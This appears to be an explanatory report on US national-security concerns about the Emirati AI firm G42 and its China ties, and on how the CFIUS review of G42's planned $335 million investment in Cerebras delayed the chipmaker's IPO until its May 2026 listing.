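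Jais 2 also shows how much the choice of rating matters. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for every token, so Jais 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2.2 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²³ calculations. The two machines together would finish in about 32 hours at their advertised 8 exaFLOPS, but would need 11 days at their dense peak of 0.96 exaFLOPS. Actual training would take longer because no cluster runs at its peak throughout.

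Although the machines stayed in the United States, the Jais 2 developers published both versions of the model for anyone to download, under a license that allows commercial use. They also offer the larger version as a chat app that runs on Cerebras hardware. According to Semafor, G42 trained Jais in the United States partly because it had much less computing power at home.

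## Why did US officials distrust G42?

US officials feared that American AI technology would reach China through G42. The company bought from American suppliers while dealing with Huawei and other Chinese firms, and its chairman was a foreign government's national security adviser. There is good evidence of G42's Chinese ties, several of which it has acknowledged, but much weaker evidence that it passed sensitive technology to China. That allegation relies mainly on US intelligence from 2022, which the Financial Times made public in October 2025 and which G42 calls false.

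The transfer US officials feared could happen only if American technology reached G42, G42 had Chinese partners, and the technology or something made with it passed to those partners.

### American technology at G42

Much of the public case against G42 comes from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 3 January 2024, its Republican chairman, Mike Gallagher, wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, warning that G42's American partners sold export-controlled products that were at risk of being diverted to users the US government had not approved. The committee's summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), lists Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI among those partners.

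The US government was more willing to approve chip exports to the UAE when an American company would run the chips. The Biden administration granted licenses that let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 GPUs there, and licenses approved in September 2025 allowed the equivalent of another 60,400. G42 waited longer for approval. According to a Bloomberg report cited in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, the US cleared billions of dollars' worth of chips for the UAE in October 2025, but the first license included none for G42. The Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy 35,000 Nvidia chips the following month, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security FOR SALE*.

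### Chinese partners and shareholdings

Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company under US sanctions, supplied equipment for G42's data centers. Before G42 existed, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, held a senior post at Pegasus, an Emirati company that signed an agreement with Huawei in 2017, according to The Wire China. Pegasus belonged to DarkMatter, an Emirati firm that developed surveillance tools. DarkMatter closed after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it.

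That last detail comes from *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper published in early 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its four authors visited the UAE in late 2024 and interviewed officials and executives. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but did not fund the research or writing.

G42 also worked with BGI, a Chinese genetics company. In March 2023, BIS put BGI subsidiaries on its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that exporters need a license to supply with controlled items. Gallagher argued that G42's computing power could help BGI analyze genetic data it had collected from Americans.

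G42's investment arm, 42XFund, held shares in Chinese technology companies, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the online retailer JD.com. A G42 representative also told CSIS about stakes in xFusion and Honor, both former Huawei businesses.

The messaging app ToTok raised a different worry. A New York Times investigation found that the Emirati government used it to spy on millions of phones, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The Wire China reported that Xiao and G42 helped create the app using technology from Yeecall, a Beijing company. This evidence does not establish that American technology or users' data went to China.

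In November 2023 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies had warned about G42, and that the CIA had compiled a profile of Xiao. The profile's conclusions are not public, according to The Decoder. Two days after the report, Xiao said he had not finished reading it, according to Gordon's *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report* (2023). In December he told the Financial Times, in remarks quoted by The Blaze, that G42 had never had "deep AI research relationships" with Chinese companies and would now stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying, "We cannot work with both sides."

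In a letter a month later, Gallagher asked Commerce to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates, including Yeecall, to the Entity List, and to explain by 2 February any decision to leave one off. He also accused Xiao of working with a network of companies that supported the Chinese military, citing documents that the committee had reviewed but that the letter does not reproduce. But Commerce later licensed chip sales to G42.

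### What may have reached China

Gallagher warned that Huawei could obtain American hardware through G42 or use it remotely through G42's cloud services, but he documented no case of either. US intelligence believed that Beijing was trying to exploit its relationship with G42 to get American technology and research, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, which summarizes a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation. Such an attempt could have failed or happened without G42's knowledge.

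The most serious allegation is that G42 gave Huawei technology that China then used to extend the range of two air-to-air missiles, the PL-15 and PL-17. US agencies received this intelligence in 2022. Middle East Eye reported that two of the Financial Times' sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight. G42 rejected "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

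US officials disagreed over whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would benefit, and even if the intelligence was right, the UAE may not have broken any law. It is also unclear whether the technology was American. The Senate Democrats call it American, but neither Middle East Eye nor The Week does. If G42 or another non-American company developed it, the episode would be evidence that G42 was willing to supply China with sensitive technology, but not that American products had leaked. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, calls the report unconfirmed but urges the US government to consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE while it reviews the intelligence.

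The intelligence affected US policy long before the public heard of it. The White House sent senior officials to tell Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE had to choose between the United States and China for its AI industry. Raimondo reportedly warned Emirati officials, "one strike and you're out".

### What G42 changed

G42 made or began four main changes, and outsiders can test some of them better than others.

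| Change | What is public | Who checks | What outsiders have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of Chinese shares | G42's statement, but not the terms it agreed with Washington | Not disclosed | The fund moved to another firm under Sheikh Tahnoon |
| Removal of Huawei equipment | G42's statement and its estimate of the value | Microsoft | Microsoft says its staff watched some of the work |
| Security and customer checks agreed with Microsoft | The subjects covered | The two companies and, reportedly, US defense contractors | Researchers toured one data center |
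| Monitoring of American chips in the UAE | A general description | US officials would have access | G42 is running a pilot |

The share sale is the least convincing. A senior G42 representative told CSIS that the company gave up its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. The following February, 42XFund told the Financial Times that it had "divested from all its investments in China". But in July, Bloomberg (2024) reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of the fund, and described the fund as holding stakes in parts of ByteDance and JD.com. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both G42 and Lunate, so he seems to have kept control of the shares after G42 gave them up.

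Selling its stakes in Chinese companies such as ByteDance would have reduced G42's financial interest in China, but it would not have settled the main concern, which was that chips or software could reach China through G42.

Removing Chinese hardware was more costly and more relevant. G42 told CSIS that it had scrapped equipment worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, although one representative admitted that much of it had already lost a good deal of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had visited G42's sites and seen Huawei equipment being stripped out. Microsoft had an interest in the matter because it had invested $1.5 billion in G42, but it also depended on US export licenses, so a false account would have been risky. Fortune (2024) reported that White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called Microsoft's investment a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

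CIA officer Jonny Gannon helped bring these changes about. He went to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to assess whether the US could trust G42, and Emirati officials learned through him what Washington wanted, according to The Jerusalem Post's account of the Wall Street Journal investigation. NDTV adds that when US intelligence found possible problems in G42's Chinese links, he hinted at them so that the Emiratis could respond. The hints gave G42 a chance to fix real problems, but they could also have revealed which ones the Americans were able to detect.

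Microsoft's investment came with assurances set out in a contract called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it binds only Microsoft and G42, which consulted their governments while drafting it. It covers cybersecurity and physical security, export controls, data protection, responsible AI and "know your customer" checks, which establish who is using a service. Microsoft (2024) called it the first of its kind. Neither that announcement nor Microsoft's longer account in 2025 describes a penalty for breaking the agreement or names an outside inspector.

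CSIS cites a Semafor report that contractors for the US Defense Department audit the data centers that Microsoft operates with G42. The companies' deal also reportedly bars G42 from using Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and requires G42 to get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries.

CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. Its security seemed consistent with normal American commercial practice. The researchers found no evidence against G42's claims but could not fully verify them. They also questioned whether commercial security would be enough against a foreign intelligence service.

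As its newest offer, G42 is testing a system that would use cryptography to track the work done on American chips in the UAE and let US officials see who is using them, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, praised it as a voluntary framework. The Senate Democrats distrust a related plan that G42 announced in February 2026 because it lets a company that wants American chips help set the standards for safeguarding them.

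### Did G42 break with China?

G42's supporters can point to the costs the company has borne, including the scrapped hardware. An executive also told CSIS that compliance had made the company too expensive and was driving customers to less strict competitors. Supporters also argue that refusing American technology would have pushed Abu Dhabi toward Beijing. When the US eased its export rules for the UAE in July 2026, Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, rejected some of the criticism as "inaccurate" (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

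Skeptics answer that G42 is only one part of a state that still works closely with China. In *Microsoft/G42 AI Partnership EXPLAINED* (2024), the House committee acknowledged that G42 had cut some Chinese ties, but noted that the UAE's president had just visited China and described AI as an area for closer cooperation. Gallagher's successor, John Moolenaar, and House Foreign Affairs Chairman Michael McCaul asked for a classified briefing and a formal intelligence assessment of G42. Bloomberg reported that some Pentagon officials also doubted the company would separate from China entirely.

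Other Emirati companies have kept their Chinese partners. In February 2024, the state-owned telecommunications company e& signed a new agreement with Huawei covering infrastructure, including data centers. At the time, e& owned 40% of Khazna, which was building Microsoft's data centers. e& announced the sale of that stake a year later. One Emirati strategist told CSIS that a complete break with China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

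Both sides draw broader conclusions than the public evidence supports. G42 very probably removed Huawei equipment, a physical change that visitors could see. It is much harder to establish whether G42 keeps Chinese users off its computers, because it has to keep that promise every day and checking requires records of who logs in. US agencies may have such records. Their decision to license chips suggests they were satisfied or thought the benefits outweighed the remaining risk.

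Four days before President Trump took office in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business. The Senate Democrats suggest that later decisions in the UAE's favor may have been made in return for the money. They describe a sequence of events but give no direct evidence of an exchange. The shift toward G42 had also already begun under President Biden, whose administration supported the Microsoft deal and approved chip licenses for Microsoft's data centers in the UAE.

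### Evidence about Cerebras systems

None of these accounts alleges that a Cerebras computer, or anything made with one, was diverted to China. Gallagher did not name Cerebras in his letter. Middle East Eye and The Week do not mention the company when they report the missile intelligence, which dates from the year before G42 agreed to pay for the first Condor Galaxy machine. The Senate Democrats object to CFIUS's clearance of G42's investment in Cerebras, but they cite G42's record and no misuse of Cerebras's products. Some of G42's harshest critics have therefore not claimed a diversion, though that does not prove that nothing passed to China.

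Gallagher's concerns extended to two of Cerebras's partners. Inception, a co-developer of Jais, was among the 13 subsidiaries and affiliates on his list. He also asked BIS to investigate whether G42 and Xiao were using MBZUAI, among other partners, for illicit technology transfer. He wrote that the university had extensive relationships with Chinese universities under US export controls and that Xiao held a leadership position at MBZUAI, but he gave no example of a transfer. When MBZUAI overtook G42 in 2025, Cerebras's largest customer was still an organization that had worried the committee.

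The documented Condor Galaxy machines are all in the United States, so smuggling the hardware to China would be difficult. A Chinese user could more easily rent time on the machines through an intermediary or obtain a model trained on them. Obtaining Jais 2 would not even require deception, because it is free to download. It is harder for outsiders to tell who has access to the machines themselves, and G42's monitoring pilot would not help because it covers chips in the UAE.

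## What shares did G42 agree to buy, and why could CFIUS review the purchase?

In May 2024 G42 agreed to buy 22,851,296 preferred shares in Cerebras at $14.66 each, or $335.0 million in total, for a stake above 5%. CFIUS could review the purchase if it gave G42 control of Cerebras or certain lesser rights, such as a board seat or access to technical secrets. The companies later made the shares non-voting and argued that this put the sale outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. A minority investor can come under review even without votes, but the companies could still have been right if G42 received neither control nor any of those lesser rights.

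### The price and the size of the stake

Holders of preferred shares are usually paid before ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closes down. These preferred shares would have converted one for one into ordinary shares when Cerebras went public.

G42 had first bought shares in November 2021, paying about $40 million for 1.4 million shares, or roughly 1% of the company. The 2024 price was 47% lower than the $27.74 a share it paid then. At the 2021 price, $335 million would have bought about 12.1 million shares, a little over half the number G42 was due to receive.

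The large discount is better evidence of how far Cerebras's value had fallen than of special treatment for G42, its biggest customer. Cerebras offered the same $14.66 share price to everyone in the financing round, and other investors paid it when they bought $40 million of shares in July and August 2024. The company had also lost about $305 million over 2022 and 2023.

Cerebras's August 2024 draft prospectus put G42's future stake at "more than 5%" and left the exact figure blank. The stake was probably well above 5%. If 1.4 million shares were about 1% of the company in 2021, Cerebras had around 140 million shares at the time. Adding the 28.6 million in the new round gives about 169 million, and G42's 24.3 million would have been about 14% of that. This estimate is rough because "about 1%" is a rounded figure and Cerebras also issued shares to its staff. But 24.3 million would still be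 about 11% of the roughly 223 million shares outstanding in June 2026, after Cerebras had raised far more money.

G42 was to supply four-fifths of the $420 million round. Alpha Wave, an existing shareholder with a link to Abu Dhabi, was to invest another $45 million. The general partner of one Alpha Wave fund (the company that manages the fund) is jointly owned by New York's Alpha Wave Global and Lunate, Sheikh Tahnoon's other investment firm. Cerebras made only G42's purchase conditional on CFIUS approval, and nothing in its account of the round suggests that G42 and Alpha Wave planned to vote together. Still, a reviewer interested in Abu Dhabi's influence would have had reason to look at both investments.

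G42's purchase also had to clear a waiting period under US antitrust law. Cerebras could not spend the $335 million G42 had promised until the approvals came through.

### How the option tied shares to orders

Under the same agreement, G42 could earn the right to buy more Cerebras stock if it, or a third party working with it, placed a single order for more than $500 million of machines. G42 could then spend 10% of the order's value on stock at a 17.5% discount, for orders of up to $5 billion in total. The $1.43 billion of purchases it had already promised did not count. The option would expire if G42 had not reached the threshold by 31 December 2025.

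After a public offering, Cerebras would apply the discount to the average closing price of its shares over the 30 days before G42 reached the threshold:

number of shares = (10% × value of the order) ÷ (82.5% × average share price)

If G42 placed a $500 million order, the bottom of the range, when the average price was $20, it could spend $50 million on about 3.03 million shares at $16.50 each. Those shares would be worth $60.6 million on the market. The table shows how the result changes with order size and share price.

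| Orders | Average share price | G42 pays per share | G42 spends | Shares received | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500M | $20 | $16.50 | $50M | 3.03M | $60.6M |
| $500M | $40 | $33.00 | $50M | 1.52M | $60.6M |
| $5B | $20 | $16.50 | $500M | 30.3M | $606M |
| $5B | $40 | $33.00 | $500M | 15.2M | $606M |

G42's gain is about 2.1% of the order, whatever the share price. Financially, the option was therefore a modest rebate, which G42 could collect only by investing at least another $50 million. Its effect on ownership could have been much larger. At $20 a share, $5 billion of orders would have let G42 buy more new shares than in the original purchase.

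While Cerebras remained private, it would instead apply the discount to the price in its latest arm's-length sale of preferred shares, excluding the $14.66 round. Without a newer sale, that price was the $27.74 paid in 2021, and G42 would have paid $22.89 a share. The option was therefore of little use to G42 unless Cerebras went public or its value recovered.

The threshold also favored large single orders. One order of $1 billion would have let G42 buy $100 million of stock, but ten separate orders of $100 million would not have let it buy any. G42's stake could grow as Cerebras came to depend on it more for sales. CFIUS could not have known in 2024 how large the stake would become, because that depended on future orders and a future share price. G42 also needed the committee's approval for any shares it bought through the option.

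### The fall-back clause

Under the companies' plan, if CFIUS had not approved the purchase by 28 February 2025, Cerebras would create a new class of non-voting securities for G42. These would rank equally with the preferred shares and carry the same rights except the vote. If CFIUS approved the purchase later, G42 could exchange each one for an ordinary voting share.

Cerebras and G42 promised that if CFIUS or the president blocked the non-voting securities as well, they would use "reasonable best efforts" to agree on a substitute under which G42 would pay and receive the same amounts as if it had owned them. They did not specify its form, but it could have been a contract under which Cerebras paid G42 cash as its own share price rose.

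Under the clause, the non-voting securities would protect both sides, since Cerebras would get its $335 million and G42 would share in any rise in the company's value. The last step was only a promise to negotiate, so Cerebras could not safely budget for money that depended on it.

CFIUS might have been able to review a substitute contract too. Treasury's rules generally exclude ordinary loans, but they can cover a financing arrangement that gives a foreign investor a share of profits or other rights typical of ownership. A contract designed to copy the returns on stock could fall under review for that reason.

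The February deadline was also the last day for G42 to prepay for its $1.43 billion of purchases and for Alpha Wave to buy its shares. If both met it, Cerebras would have the sales money and the investment by the end of that month, whether or not CFIUS had approved G42's voting rights.

### How CFIUS gets jurisdiction

CFIUS can review an investment only if it involves a foreign investor and an American business. Here, G42 was the foreign investor and Cerebras the American business. The committee's jurisdiction then rests mainly on either its power over deals that could give the foreign investor control or its newer power over some minority stakes.

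Treasury defines control as the power to decide important matters at a company, whether or not the investor uses it. These matters include selling the main assets, closing a research site, ending a major contract and choosing senior managers. An investor can get this power through a large block of votes, seats on the board, a contract or an arrangement to act with others. Standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a veto over the sale of the whole company, do not normally amount to control.

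G42 would probably not have controlled Cerebras through its votes. A stake of 11% to 14% would have been large, but several American investment funds also held more than 5% each, and four of them had people on the board. The rules exempt an investor from the control test if it acquires 10% or less of the votes purely as a passive investment. With voting shares, G42 would probably have exceeded 10%, and it would have struggled to show a purely passive purpose because Cerebras described it as a "partner, customer, and investor" and offered it more stock in return for larger orders.

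The G42 deal fit the second route better. A minority stake is a "covered investment" only if the American company is in one of three sensitive fields: critical technologies, critical infrastructure or the personal data of US citizens. Critical technologies include many items on the Commerce Department's export control list, among them the advanced AI chips that BIS controls for regional stability. Cerebras designs its own processors and told investors that some components of its products fell under the October 2023 chip rule, so it was almost certainly a critical-technology business.

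The foreign investor must also receive at least one of the following:

- access to important technical information that is not public;
- a seat on the board, the right to nominate a director, or a place as an observer, who attends meetings without voting;
- a part in substantive decisions about critical technologies, other than by voting its shares.

CFIUS review has no minimum stake. An investor with 1% can come under review if it has an observer at board meetings, while an investor with 14% may fall outside review if it has no such rights. The small size of G42's 2021 purchase therefore did not automatically exempt it.

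"Technical information" covers unpublished knowledge needed to design, make or test a critical technology, such as the methods that let Cerebras keep a whole wafer working despite faults in the silicon. It does not include sales figures or budgets. An investor can count as taking part in decisions by holding a veto, sitting on a committee or advising the people who decide, provided the decisions concern the use, development, acquisition or release of the technology.

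Investors from a few allied countries can be exempt from the covered-investment rules if they meet further conditions. In 2024 those countries were Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, so the exemption would not have helped G42.

### When companies have to file

Congress and the Treasury have made two kinds of filing compulsory. One is required when a foreign investor acquires at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive American business and a foreign government holds at least 49% of that investor. G42's planned stake was too small for this rule to apply, so reviewers did not need to determine how much of G42 the Abu Dhabi state owned, through Mubadala or otherwise. G42's other owners in June 2024 included a company in the Royal Group and the family office of the American investor Ray Dalio.

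The other kind of mandatory filing depends on export controls. If an American company makes a critical technology that it would need a license to export to the foreign investor, the parties must file before completing a covered investment or a deal that could give the investor control. Cerebras's existing license to send CS-2s to G42 would not have removed the duty to file, because that duty depends on whether the export requires a license.

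If G42 was to receive even one of the three rights, the companies almost certainly had to file either a short declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before closing. The penalty for failing to file can be as high as the value of the deal, which here was $335 million, so both companies had a strong reason to be careful when deciding whether the rights they had agreed on were among those three.

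Cerebras and G42 gave "voluntary notice" of the sale of voting shares, according to NBC Miami. G42 may still have been due to receive one or more of the three rights, because lawyers commonly call any full filing a voluntary notice, even when the parties would otherwise have had to submit a declaration. The companies may also have filed because clearance would protect them against a later review.

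Because the filing requirement is tied to export licenses, BIS can change who must file with CFIUS. After BIS eased its controls on the UAE in July 2026, a similar purchase by G42 might no longer require a filing. CFIUS could still review the purchase if it gave G42 one of the three rights.

### Would non-voting shares have escaped review?

After giving notice, the companies changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares from the start, and in September 2024 they asked to withdraw the notice. Wang, Cherney and Hu reported for Reuters that the companies argued the new arrangement should not require a CFIUS review. EnterpriseAM later presented the companies' legal position as fact, writing that the switch meant the sale "did not require a CFIUS review." Parties need the committee's permission to withdraw a notice, so changing the shares did not end the case by itself.

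The argument is strongest against a claim that G42 would have controlled Cerebras. Without votes on the new shares, G42 would have had only the votes from its 2021 purchase, roughly 1% of the total and too few to elect directors or block a merger. CFIUS would have had to find another source of control, such as a contract that let G42 decide important matters at Cerebras.

The lack of a vote has little bearing on whether this was a covered investment. The rules apply to the purchase of equity, which includes non-voting stock. None of the three rights depends on a vote, and the third expressly excludes voting. A non-voting shareholder can still observe board meetings, read chip designs or advise on the next processor. The fall-back clause removed only the vote, so if the preferred shares came with an observer seat, the non-voting securities would have come with one too.

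It therefore matters whether G42 was to get any of those other rights. In its account of the financing, Cerebras mentions no board seat, board observer or access to technical information for G42. It also planned to end all shareholders' special rights to choose directors when it went public. This supports the companies' case, but investors sometimes receive additional rights in side letters, so a reviewer would need to read those as well as the share agreement.

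The supply contracts complicate the matter because such a close customer may learn things about a product that the public does not know. G42 owned Condor Galaxy machines, and one of its subsidiaries developed AI models with Cerebras's engineers. Most of this knowledge would concern how to run the machines, not how to design or manufacture them. The companies could also argue that G42 had this access as a customer and would keep it without buying any shares. CFIUS could answer that the companies signed the share agreement and a major supply agreement in the same month, and should not be able to avoid review by putting the sensitive rights in the supply agreement. Congress gave the committee authority over deals designed to evade its rules, but openly removing a vote and telling CFIUS about it is not in itself evasion.

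The right to convert the shares later raises a separate problem, because non-voting shares that the holder can convert at any time differ very little from voting shares. When an investor buys an interest that it can convert into voting stock, Treasury's rules direct CFIUS to consider how soon the conversion could happen, whether the investor controls the timing, and whether the size of the resulting stake is already known. Under the fall-back clause, G42 could convert only after CFIUS approved, which favored the companies on the first two points. The third point weighed against them, because the shares converted one for one and the number of voting shares was therefore known.

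By the time Cerebras went public, ordinary votes mattered much less. In the company's May 2026 filing (Cerebras, 2026), Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry 20, and Class N shares carry none but each converts into one Class A share. Class B would hold about 99.2% of the voting power after the offering, so even a large investor in Class A stock would have almost no say through its votes. Such an investor could still learn a great deal from a board seat.

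The companies were therefore right only if G42's non-voting shares came without any of the three rights and no other agreement gave it control. The public description of the deal is consistent with both conditions. It was still reasonable for CFIUS to check, because the parties' own fallback clause allowed for the committee or the president blocking the non-voting securities too.

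## How did the review delay the public offering, and how did it end?

The review held up Cerebras's first offering from October 2024 until late March 2025 and ended without a formal decision. CFIUS let the companies withdraw their notice after they agreed in principle to loosen their contracts, and G42 never bought the $335 million of shares. Cerebras stayed private for another year, mostly for other reasons, and listed in May 2026 at $185 a share. By then G42 had obtained 3.5 million non-voting shares through two warrants.

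### The CFIUS clock

The 120-day limit on a CFIUS case starts when the committee accepts a notice as complete, which can be weeks after the companies submit it. Cerebras and G42 submitted theirs in July 2024. If CFIUS had accepted it by the end of that month, the review and investigation would have finished by late October, and any presidential decision would have come by late November.

A request to withdraw also doesn't close the case until CFIUS agrees. Otherwise, companies that expected a refusal could withdraw, complete the deal and leave the government to undo it. When it consents, CFIUS can set a date for refiling, impose temporary protections or track what the companies do next.

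Withdrawal does not protect companies as clearance does. If they complete the deal afterwards, the committee can still review it.

### The first attempt to list

Cerebras began preparing to go public before it notified CFIUS. It submitted the first confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) on 17 June 2024. According to GovConExec, the company expected CFIUS clearance by October, about when a 90-day case would have ended.

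In September the companies made G42's shares non-voting and asked to withdraw the notice. Cerebras filed its S-1 publicly on 30 September, while that request was pending. Cerebras (2024) announced the filing without a price range or the number of shares for sale, which is normal at that stage. In October it called off the next step, a roadshow of meetings to present its shares to large investors. Renaissance Capital (2025) reported that the offering would have raised an estimated $800 million and that Cerebras never updated the prospectus.

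Companies usually keep the legal and accounting costs of a planned offering on their books until they can subtract them from the proceeds. Cerebras had no such costs on its books at the end of 2024, which suggests that it had already written off what it spent on its first attempt to go public.

### Why a pending review stopped the offering

No law required Cerebras to wait for the review to end before going public. Mayer Brown's *Navigating Complexities for Tech General Counsels* (2024) lists the deals CFIUS can review as those that could give a foreigner control, certain minority investments and some real estate purchases. An American company's sale of stock to the public is not in itself one of them. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems faces delays in IPO as CFIUS review remains unresolved* (2025) therefore overstates CFIUS's role in reporting that the offering needed its approval. But Cerebras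 had strong commercial reasons to wait.

Cerebras could not tell buyers how much of the company they would own or how much cash it would have. It had about 136 million shares outstanding at the end of 2024, counting preferred stock, and G42's purchase would have increased that by 22.9 million, or about a sixth. The $335 million from G42 was equal to two-fifths of the offering's expected proceeds, and Cerebras was losing money.

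The timing also created a legal risk. A prospectus has to be accurate when the shares go on sale, so if CFIUS had imposed conditions during the roadshow, Cerebras would have had to amend it and give investors time to reconsider. If the president had blocked the purchase a week after the listing, shareholders might have sued. Cerebras did warn in the *Risk Factors* chapter of its 2024 prospectus that attention to the Middle East might lead the government to deny it necessary approvals, but such a warning is less reassuring when the decision could come within weeks.

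The unfinished deal also distorted Cerebras's accounts. Cerebras had promised to sell shares at $14.66, and by September 2024 it estimated they were worth $27.02. Accounting rules required it to record the gap as a liability and each increase in the gap as a loss. In the third quarter of 2024 it had an operating loss of $19.4 million but a net loss of $309.3 million, and the share agreements account for most of the difference. If Cerebras had updated its prospectus that winter, it would have had to explain that net loss to investors.

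Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that going public without clarity on G42's investment was risky for Cerebras (carried by CP24 as *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on*). Investors could also see that G42, the buyer under review, supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue. If the case had soured relations between the two companies, Cerebras could have lost well over the $335 million investment.

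### The outcome in March 2025

Reuters reported the further delay on 25 March 2025. CFIUS agreed to the withdrawal two days later. On 31 March Cerebras announced that it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

Accounts of the outcome differed. NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO* said Cerebras had been cleared to sell shares to G42. A Cerebras spokesperson told AGBI that the company had cleared the government's review. EnterpriseAM's *G42 cleared to buy non-voting shares in chipmaker Cerebras* reported that the purchase needed no review and was "finally going through."

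Cerebras gave a fuller account in its May 2026 prospectus. After discussions with CFIUS, the companies had agreed in principle to make two changes:

- G42 would leave the existing share agreement, and any purchase would take place under a new agreement for non-voting preferred stock.
- The companies would remove the pricing and volume commitments from their May 2024 supply agreement.

CFIUS granted the withdrawal on the basis of those statements. It did not approve the purchase, so "clearance" and "approval" are legally wrong. The companies argued that the sale needed no review, but nothing in Cerebras's account suggests that CFIUS agreed. If the committee had found that it lacked jurisdiction, it would not have needed to rely on promises about the contracts. Cerebras's original wording, that it had resolved all open issues, fits the facts best, though the company did not say how it had resolved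 them.

These two changes are the only known conditions. Cerebras mentions no signed agreement with the government to reduce security risks. Reuters reported that G42 had signed a national security agreement the year before, but as part of its deal with Microsoft.

CFIUS was probably concerned about G42's influence as a customer as well as its rights as a shareholder. The companies had already given up G42's vote in September 2024, but CFIUS left their withdrawal request open for six months and agreed to it only after they had also offered to cut back the supply agreement.

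### Why the review took so long

About eight months passed between the notice and the withdrawal, twice the 120-day limit. CFIUS may have accepted the notice late, or the companies may have restarted the 120-day period by refiling.

Reuters' sources blamed the delay on the change of administration in January 2025. The White House had not filled several important posts, including assistant Treasury secretary, the official who oversees CFIUS. The remaining officials had the authority to approve the deal, but several CFIUS lawyers said G42's past ties to Huawei made approval politically risky. National security lawyers said staff may also have become more cautious after Elon Musk's team cut thousands of federal jobs. Jim Secreto, a former Treasury and Commerce official, said staff would want to brief the new policymakers and get their agreement before acting on a high-profile case.

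The vacancies can explain only the later part of the delay. Cerebras had called off its roadshow three months before President Trump took office, and his administration had the case for 66 days before the withdrawal. The vacancies also did not prevent a decision, since CFIUS acted two days after Reuters reported them.

The change of administration may still have kept Cerebras from getting a decision around the end of 2024, when the investment had "appeared poised for approval," according to CP24. But the companies did not agree to change the supply agreement until early 2025, so they probably spent part of the wait negotiating. G42's history and its contracts are more likely reasons that the review was not finished by October, and the new administration may have added two or three months.

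### Why Cerebras still did not list in 2025

Cerebras executives had told people close to them that they would go ahead with the offering once the review ended, but market conditions were poor. NBC Miami reported that few technology companies had gone public since 2021, and that shares in CoreWeave, an AI cloud company that had listed the week before, fell 7% on the day of Cerebras's announcement.

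The prospectus was also out of date. Its financial results stopped at June 2024, and it described a share purchase and a supply agreement that the companies were about to abandon. G42 had until 15 April 2025 to buy the shares. After that, either side could end the share agreement, but they did not formally remove G42 from it until the third quarter, at about the same time as they ended the supply agreement.

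Cerebras's business was also changing quickly. As it added data centers for its cloud service, its operating loss doubled from $28.5 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $57.2 million in the second, and its gross margin fell from 41.8% to 31.1%. MBZUAI, which is in the same city as G42, was replacing G42 as Cerebras's largest customer. A prospectus issued that summer would have shown both the widening losses and the change in main customer.

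Cerebras then raised money from private investors instead. In September and October 2025 it sold them $1.1 billion of preferred stock at $36.23 a share, which valued the company at $8.1 billion. Fidelity's funds bought $700 million of it, nearly as much as the first offering was expected to raise.

Feldman said at the time that the funding would not affect the plan to go public, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025). Days later, on 3 October, Cerebras withdrew the S-1. Feldman said the company still intended to list but first had to update its finances and its description of the cloud and inference business, according to Particle News' *Cerebras Withdraws IPO Filing, Plans to Refile After $1.1 Billion Raise*, an automated news summary. Cerebras also asked the SEC to credit its filing fees for future use, which supports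 his account.

Other accounts put more weight on the government. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025) linked the withdrawal to scrutiny from US regulators, and Renaissance Capital's *The AI Chip IPO That Almost Got Blocked* (2026) called the first filing "government-blocked," though no agency blocked it. By October 2025 the CFIUS notice had been closed for six months, and G42's right to buy had lapsed. Feldman's reasons better explain the withdrawal itself, but the review was still an indirect cause, because without it Cerebras might have listed in 2024 with a current prospectus.

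### The 2026 listing

Cerebras filed its new S-1 on 17 April 2026, and the offering grew over the next four weeks. In March, people familiar with the plans had expected it to raise about $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). On 4 May, Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed selling 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, or up to $3.5 billion. On 13 May, the company set the final terms at 30 million shares for $185 each, or $5.55 billion.

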